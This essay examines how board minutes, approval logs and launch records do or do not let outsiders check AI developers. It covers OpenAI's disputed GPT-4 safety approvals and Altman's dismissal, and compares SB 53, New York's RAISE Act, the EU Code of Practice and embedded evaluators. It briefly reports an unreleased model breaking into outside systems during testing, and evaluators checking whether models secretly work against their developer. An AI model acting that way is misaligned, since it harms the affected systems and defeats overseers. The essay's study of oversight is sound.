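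Lawyers tend to worry about recordings that are kept after a meeting. In Bank Director's *How Much is Too Much?*, Mark Nuccio of the law firm Ropes & Gray advises boards against keeping recordings of any kind. He accepts that a secretary might occasionally need one to prepare the minutes of a sensitive meeting, but says the company should never save it. In his experience, recording discourages "useful give and take", and lawyers defending a company prefer a short written record from which to prepare witnesses. A short record helps the company defend itself, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to find out what happened.

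The Australian guidance of 2025 described earlier lets boards draft minutes with AI, but a board that does so still has to decide when to delete the transcript. If it deletes the transcript as soon as the directors approve the minutes, they are in much the same position as FOMC members before 1993, who were taped but confident that no outsider would ever know what they said. FOMC members asked more questions under those conditions than after they came to expect publication. The study included no untaped meetings, however, so it can't show whether they would have asked even more if they had not been taped.

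Directors would also have to trust that the transcript had been deleted, because they couldn't check. The software supplier may have a backup, or a colleague may have emailed the transcript to someone who missed the meeting. FOMC members were sure, wrongly, that staff had erased their words. And because destroying records can become a crime once a lawsuit is likely, a company may have to keep the transcript of a disastrous decision while it deletes those of uneventful meetings. Investigators would then have a full account of the disastrous meeting but no transcripts of ordinary ones to compare it with.

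Using AI to draft minutes could make them less informative. If a company's template has the tool write that directors discussed and challenged each item, the phrase will appear whether or not anyone spoke, and a reader who thought it 50% likely that directors debated an item will have no reason to change that estimate. An inspector could detect this by comparing a few items in the minutes with the transcript, if she asks for it before the company deletes it.

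## OpenAI: safety approvals, a disputed vote and an unwritten inquiry

A complete transcript of OpenAI's board meetings in late 2022 would have recorded what Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the directors about safety reviews, but the directors would still have had to find out whether it was true.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2022 it ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary, but the nonprofit's board still controlled the company and had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days.

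The directors gave hardly any examples at the time. More came out in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused Altman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, the jury heard former directors and executives testify that Altman had misled them or left them uninformed, including about safety reviews.

### The deployment safety board

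OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor, had a joint panel called the deployment safety board, whose job was to review powerful new models before either company released them. Its members came from both companies and, despite its name, it was not a board of directors.

The panel offered OpenAI's directors a simple way to oversee launches. Without having to understand every test, they could ask whether the panel had approved a release, but this worked only if someone gave them the right answer.

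An approval also showed that people had looked at a model, but it was much weaker evidence that the model was safe. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was one of the directors, testified that making AI models is more like alchemy than chemistry. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner said the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### ChatGPT on Twitter

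OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported. She gave the same account under oath in a 2025 video deposition, which the jury watched in May 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes her as saying she was used to the board not being informed about things.

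Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, had already replied to the podcast, writing that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their reply explains why managers might not have thought the launch worth mentioning, and it doesn't contradict Toner. Similarly, the IT staff at TSB said nothing about testing only one data centre because they saw no risk in it.

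The directors learned of ChatGPT's release when the public did, not from any internal record. An investigator would have learned little from finding no mention of ChatGPT in the minutes of earlier meetings. A regular list of planned releases would have been more useful, provided it included releases that managers considered minor.

### Three features and one approval

That winter, Altman told the directors that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. Toner later found documentation for only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says the panel had approved only that one.

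Good minutes could have made this worse. A careful secretary would have written that, according to management, the panel had approved three enhancements. The directors would have approved the minutes as accurate, and an inspector reading them a year later would have had no reason to doubt the claim. Better drafting would not have caught the mistake, because it was in what Altman said.

The panel's own approval records could reveal it. An approval log, kept by whoever grants approvals, lists the version, date, decision and any conditions for each item. If a chief executive reports three approvals, the log should have three entries, and a director can check this in a few minutes without relying on anyone's memory.

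A missing entry is ambiguous, because a panel might approve something orally and forget to write it down. The usual remedy is a rule that nothing counts as approved until it is in the log. The discrepancy does not show that Altman lied, since he may have misunderstood what the panel had done or repeated someone else's mistake. It also does not show whether OpenAI later released the other two enhancements without approval.

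### The test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. The test was one of the red flags that led them to dismiss him, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. In Hagey's account, the directors learned of it when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

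The directors would have needed a list of what was in use as well as an approval log. If nobody submits a test for approval, the log has no entry for it, and a reader who doesn't know about the test won't notice the omission.

Suppose an inspector has an approval log and a list from the engineers' own systems showing what customers can use and when it became available. The entries below are invented.

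| Item | Approved | In use since |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 December | 9 December |
| Feature B | No entry | 9 December |
| Feature C | No entry | Not in use |
| Trial abroad | No entry | 28 November |

If the chief executive has reported that features A, B and C are all approved, the log alone shows that two of the three claims have no support. The second list shows that feature B is the urgent problem because people are already using it, whereas feature C can still go through review. The trial abroad appears only in the second list. In the real case Microsoft ran the test, so an inspector might have needed a list from Microsoft as well as one from OpenAI.

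### Two accounts of the legal advice

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided another model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

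She described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her complaint that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reports. He was giving an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove. Murati's evidence about the legal advice supports the claim that Altman falsely said no review was needed, but it doesn't establish that the model skipped its review.

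Murati uncovered the discrepancy by asking a colleague. The directors found another inconsistency in much the same way, by talking to each other. According to the article on OpenAI's safety record, Altman had falsely told one of them that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted to remove Toner from the board.

A log that had to include exemptions as well as approvals could have made Murati's check routine. She would have known whom to ask if an entry had read "no review required" and named whoever decided. The panel could record the exemption as its own decision, without mentioning the lawyers, to avoid waiving privilege over their advice.

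### What the trial settled

Altman answered the attacks on his honesty in general terms. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said "I believe so". When Molo said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). He also told the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. In 2024, Taylor and Summers had written that they found him "highly forthcoming" over six months of almost daily contact.

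He gave a fuller explanation to Ronan Farrow, a reporter who interviewed him many times for The New Yorker. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow says that Altman attributed the complaints to a wish to please people and a dislike of conflict, which he said he had at least partly overcome. Someone with those habits might well tell a worried board that an approval was settled when he only expected it to be. The false report would then be less sinister, but it would have misinformed the directors just as badly.

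Several witnesses gave similar accounts of Altman, but they were not all independent of each other. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, had written a memo for the independent directors that accused him on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that these directors had asked him for supporting screenshots. Many of the screenshots came from Murati, and he later acknowledged that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Directors who were worried about missing information were therefore building their case from a document that was meant to disappear, although a copy survived and the lawyers questioned Sutskever about it.

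Toner's discovery about the GPT-4 approvals is better evidence than the memo, because she looked for the paperwork herself. The former directors have an interest in showing that they were right to dismiss Altman, and Murati and Sutskever have since founded AI companies. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to hurt a competitor of his company xAI. These are reasons to want documents as well as testimony. The approval records are the most useful documents in any of the four episodes.

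The court never ruled on whether Altman had misled his board. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reports.

Even so, the lawsuit revealed far more about the dismissal than OpenAI had published, including thousands of pages of evidence and partial depositions of most of the main participants. But this required a very rich opponent and came more than three years after the first of these episodes, and a government inspector could not count on having such a litigant or that much time.

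### A vote against, or an abstention

In an April 2026 interview with The Verge, Farrow also raised a question about OpenAI's minutes. He said a director had apparently wanted to vote against converting OpenAI from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. By his account, a lawyer at the meeting remarked that a vote against could trigger too much scrutiny, and the company recorded the director as abstaining. OpenAI disputes this, and Farrow calls it "a factual dispute".

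Even if Farrow is right about the lawyer's remark, the minutes may be literally accurate. The director may have intended to vote no, heard the warning and decided to abstain. The minutes would then record the vote correctly but omit the objection and the reason the director dropped it. If the director voted no and somebody changed the entry, the minutes would be false, which would be more serious. Or OpenAI may be right, and the director may simply have chosen to abstain.

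The difference would have mattered to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states and were reviewing the conversion. A vote against it by one of the charity's directors would have given them an obvious reason to ask questions. An abstention is much easier to overlook, since directors also abstain when they have a conflict of interest or missed the discussion.

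An approval log would not help because it would only repeat the disputed result. An investigator would want the secretary's notes, every draft of the minutes and any message the director sent afterwards. If the director read the draft and approved it without complaint, the reasoning of Australia's High Court in the James Hardie case would support relying on the minutes. ICSA advises the secretary to ask directors to confirm a formal disagreement before recording it. Following that advice might have prevented the dispute, but only if the director could answer without a lawyer suggesting which answer was safer.

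### An inquiry without a written report

The directors who had dismissed Altman asked for an independent inquiry as a condition of leaving the board. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

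WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, and that its public statement had accurately given its reasons. It also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to its concerns. WilmerHale concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune (2024) noted at the time that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

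According to the summary, the dismissal also "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". That could be true even though directors objected to what they had heard about safety approvals. A director might think that all three GPT-4 enhancements were harmless and still be alarmed that the chief executive had wrongly reported two of them as approved. A full report could have explained whether WilmerHale had looked into those approvals and what it had concluded, but the published summary doesn't mention the deployment safety board.

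Farrow says he and his co-author, Andrew Marantz, confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. Many legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary, and he contrasts it with the firm's inquiries into Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. TSB also published Slaughter and May's report in full, even though it disagreed with parts of it.

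There is a reasonable defence of not producing a formal written report. The committee had to decide whether Altman should stay, and its members could question the lawyers directly until they were satisfied. Anyone who wanted to sue OpenAI would also have sought a written report, and Musk had filed his first lawsuit about a week before the summary came out. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), published while the inquiry was under way, quotes Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, as saying that publicising an internal investigation's findings is generally not in a company's interest. It also quotes James Park, a law professor, who warned that secrecy could make OpenAI look as if it had something to hide.

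De Bretteville's argument is a better reason for not publishing a report than for not writing one. A company can keep a privileged report to itself, as General Motors did with its lawyers' interview notes. A court might later reject the claim of privilege, but in the meantime OpenAI's future directors would have had a report to read. Three new directors joined on the day the summary appeared. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board after the inquiry had received the oral briefing, but a person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow allows that Altman may have been misinformed. If there had been a written report, new directors could have asked for a copy, which would have avoided the dispute over who had been briefed.

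Farrow also suggests that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could use Section 220 to demand the documents behind the inquiry. They might not get much, because oral briefings may leave few records besides the committee's minutes, and the committee belonged to the nonprofit's board, while investors would own shares in the business below it. The two attorneys general were best placed to demand the nonprofit's records.

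### Promises to the attorneys general

In May 2025 Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, said she would review OpenAI's new plan to make sure the nonprofit kept "appropriate control" over the for-profit company. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reprints her statement. That October, she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the conversion go ahead in return for commitments, several of which concerned OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

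The committee was to remain part of the nonprofit and keep the power to stop the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would sit on the nonprofit's board. He would not be a director of the for-profit company, but he could attend its board meetings as an observer and see the safety information the board received. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors had to put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.

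These commitments give someone outside the for-profit company's board a clear right to say no. Kolter's right to observe that board's meetings does much less to prevent the problems of 2022, because an observer who receives the same papers as the directors will have the same gaps in knowledge. He would have heard that the panel had approved three enhancements, but nobody in the meeting would have mentioned India. The committee can use its power to halt a release only if its members know the release is coming, so they need access to the approval records and to the staff who run the models.

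## What AI developers must write down about a launch

In the launch imagined at the start, a board of directors chose between waiting and releasing a model to some customers. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, managers normally make that choice, so someone who asked only for their board minutes might find that the directors had heard about a launch but never voted on it. All three companies publish a safety framework that sets out how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what must happen before a release.

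### Who decides at three developers

OpenAI staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. They send reports on those abilities and on the safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes as an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend approving the release, running more tests or strengthening the protections. OpenAI said when it updated the framework in April 2025 that "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI has also promised to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and that record could be more useful to an inspector than most board minutes.

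OpenAI's directors become involved late in a launch, when executives brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests for major models. Under arrangements that OpenAI announced in 2024, the committee can delay a release until it is satisfied, a power that OpenAI (2025) confirmed. But the committee does not have to approve a launch, so if its members hear the briefing and raise no objection, the launch goes ahead and there may be no resolution to minute. The members also depend on what executives tell them, as the directors did over the GPT-4 approvals.

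eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026. During internal testing, an unreleased model had broken into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. That level requires safeguards during development as well as at release. An inspector would need to find out who made that assessment, since a published framework may describe a team that has since moved.

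Anthropic's main document is a Risk Report on its models in general, produced every three to six months. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the report includes threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. The reviews are valuable because the company has to revisit its reasons after seeing some of the results. But a report that covers several months may not explain why Anthropic released a particular model on a particular day.

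Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy left deployment decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The board has to approve a Risk Report only in special cases. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, one such case is a decision that rests partly on marginal risk. The marginal risk argument is roughly that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already create. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors, must also approve the report.

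It makes sense to involve the board at that point, because managers under commercial pressure will too easily accept the argument that "our competitors are doing it anyway". However, the people who write the report also decide whether it relies on that argument. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust some means of checking, including regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 took effect in July) has rules on redacting the published reports, so an inspector would want the unredacted ones.

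Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of new models, according to Google (2026). An earlier version of the company's framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) required an "appropriate corporate governance body" to approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The framework's examples of such bodies were internal councils, not the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now has a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, calls that section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

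A company can properly decide launches below board level. Directors who meet a few times a year can't assess every test, and a bank's directors don't approve every loan. But company law's rules on minutes don't cover a Safety Advisory Group or a Launch Review forum, just as they didn't cover the Post Office's weekly calls about Horizon. These groups will keep good records only if the company chooses to or a law on AI requires it.

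### Results, reasons and objections

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework that covers how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

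California therefore gets a general description of how a developer decides and a summary of each model's test results. The act doesn't require a record of the argument over any one launch. Its whistleblower rule comes closest to requiring a record of dissent. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for staff to report serious dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Those quarterly papers could show an inspector which warnings had reached the board, if the inspector had a right to see them.

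California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the act will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that rewrote the act largely on the model of California's law, which has no such rule. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department also supervises banks, so it has plenty of experience reading minutes, but the act mainly covers published frameworks, reports on new models and safety incidents.

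The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to explain their reasons much more fully. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a convenient way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's act. A signatory normally has to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed. Signatories must also keep track of key decisions about managing these risks.

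| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since 2 August 2026, under the AI Act |
| Test results | Published summary | Published summary | Detailed report to the AI Office |
| Reasons for a particular launch | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Rejected alternatives | Not required | Not required | Not expressly required |
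| Who objected, and why | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the invented launch, California's act would probably have required the developer to publish some version of the finding that the model helped with network intrusion in 6 of 200 attempts. In Europe, the developer would also have had to explain why it trusted a filter that nobody had tried at full scale. Neither set of rules would have required it to record Ms Adeyemi's vote or her reason for it.

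A written justification also doesn't show how people reached a decision. Staff can write an excellent, sincere case for a launch that the chief executive settled on a month earlier. The EU's requirement to describe how the company decided should help, but a company could write only that "the relevant governance body considered the evidence and approved the release." How much the requirement helps depends largely on whether the AI Office accepts such descriptions or uses its power to demand more documents.

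### Who is inside the companies now

No government appears to have an embedded inspector at an AI developer. A voluntary arrangement under a June 2026 executive order gives US officials access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land reports that a draft had proposed 90 days. Because the access is to the models, officials can test one thoroughly without learning whether anyone at the company opposed releasing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

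The government's testing centre, a Commerce Department division now called CAISSI, may also have a problem with records. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a recent request that its officials report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If officials share their doubts about a model by phone, later investigators may find the government's reasons as hard to reconstruct as the company's.

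In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed an accord with the White House that President Trump called "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord provides for outside audits and for an independent committee of each company's board to review reports on the company's controls, but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The following month, the government's new AI task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

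The companies have since agreed to some dates, which are also voluntary. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 it should "aim to hold" a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

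Those January meetings should produce minutes, and the companies will know that the White House is interested in them. Bank supervisors' experience suggests that the minutes will describe diligent questioning whether or not much takes place. The committees will also review general controls, and a company with good controls can still make a bad decision about one model.

The outsiders who have begun working inside OpenAI are private assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR plans to look for misbehaviour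 in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would still learn something. But if a salesman told Apollo about a promise like the one in the invented launch, Apollo would need to find it in writing or persuade OpenAI to confirm it.

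Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. He has a good case, because OpenAI chose which questions the assessors would study, while an ordinary employee can follow up on a worrying remark in another department.

Current proposals would go further. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating problems. Evaluators would have access to systems, staff and documentation much as employees do. GovAI wants them to start with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend. An evaluator with that access might well see launch papers, but GovAI does not list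 the decision to launch among the starting points.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This approach suits questions with a technical answer, such as whether a monitor catches a certain kind of misbehaviour. It could also work for a launch decision if the developer had to make claims about the decision, for example that the Safety Advisory Group had seen every serious objection before it made its recommendation.

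Both proposals rest on the idea that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. For the same reason, an inspector who waited for the launch meeting would have missed the decision that mattered, to test a dangerous model without adequate containment.

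### New shareholders, new minutes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, so their directors can face oversight claims and their shareholders can use Section 220. Alphabet's shares trade publicly, Anthropic had issued a prospectus for its initial public offering by the end of September 2026, and OpenAI has reportedly been preparing to sell shares too. SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3%, before they can sue on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in SpaceX would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

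Investors in a private Delaware company also have inspection rights, but they often waive them, and they rarely want to embarrass a company whose shares they can't easily sell. After a public offering, thousands of members of the public own shares, and some have lawyers looking for grounds to sue.

A prospectus can strengthen a claim that directors failed in their duty of oversight. Duball quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that errors, misalignment or security exploits in its systems "may result in real-world consequences". Given that warning, its directors would struggle to argue that safety was a side issue. Lawyers who have read the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings will want the minutes to show that the board gave safety regular attention.

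Newly listed developers will probably be less keen to record why their directors accepted a particular risk, since a shareholder's lawyer could quote the reason after an accident. Their minutes are therefore likely to become more complete about what the board received but more guarded about how the board weighed it. That would still be better than minutes that record neither. Google's minutes would change least, because Alphabet's directors have been writing with shareholders' lawyers in mind for years.

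OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's directors must put its mission first. This duty to balance gives secretaries a reason to add to the minutes of every major decision that the board balanced all these interests. That sentence will be about as informative as "robust discussion" unless the minutes also name something the board gave up.

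### Records beyond the minutes

Because so much happens below the board, an inspector would want evidence besides the minutes, starting with signed launch approvals. A good approval records who approved the launch, which version of the model it covered, the date and the reason. It could show that a chief executive had released a model against the advice of his safety group. People also tend to think harder before signing something alone than before agreeing in a meeting.

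Signatories also think about protecting themselves, and several signatures can rest on one department's assurance, as TSB's attestations did. An executive at an AI developer could sign "in reliance on the safety team's assessment", while the safety team wrote that it had assessed only the risks it was asked about. Both statements would be true, but nobody would have taken responsibility for the other risks. An inspector could ask each signatory to write down the best argument against the launch, but this would stop working once the legal department circulated a standard answer.

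Written dissents are rarer but often more revealing, because the writer describes the danger before anyone knows the outcome. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident, and the company ignored them. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. Those emails are much better evidence than a board paper written after the incident would be.

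The lack of a dissent proves as little at an AI developer as it does on a bank's board, and people can also dissent to protect themselves. If a safety researcher formally objects to nine launches out of ten, then when a launch goes wrong he will very likely have a record of opposing it, but his objection could not have helped anyone identify the dangerous launch. Managers can limit dissent by asking people to raise concerns informally first, so that the file includes only objections from people they couldn't persuade.

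If an inspector could have only one of these sources, the best choice would probably be drafts and version histories of risk reports. Suppose an early draft states that skilled attackers can get past the filter, and a draft from nine days later states only that the filter "substantially reduces" the risk. The inspector can ask why the wording changed, and the version history shows who changed it. Somebody may have improved the filter between drafts, but then there should be new test results. Meta's earlier slides were useful in the same way.

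Staff who know that an inspector reads drafts will start settling the wording in conversation. They may also write in a private file and paste the finished text into the official one. An inspector could notice this, because it is odd for a long report by a dozen people to have only one version. Deceiving an inspector this way takes the cooperation of everyone who worked on the report, whereas one careful lawyer can make a set of minutes uninformative.

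An inspector who attends the decision meeting can hear what people claim before a secretary edits it for the minutes, and can check it with someone else the same afternoon. But a developer, like the banks that the Dutch central bank observed, can hold the real argument the day before. If the inspector attends, the company can also defend itself after an accident by pointing out that a government official heard the whole plan and didn't object. She can announce at the start that silence is not approval, but after sitting through the meeting she may be reluctant to report that the decision was obviously reckless.
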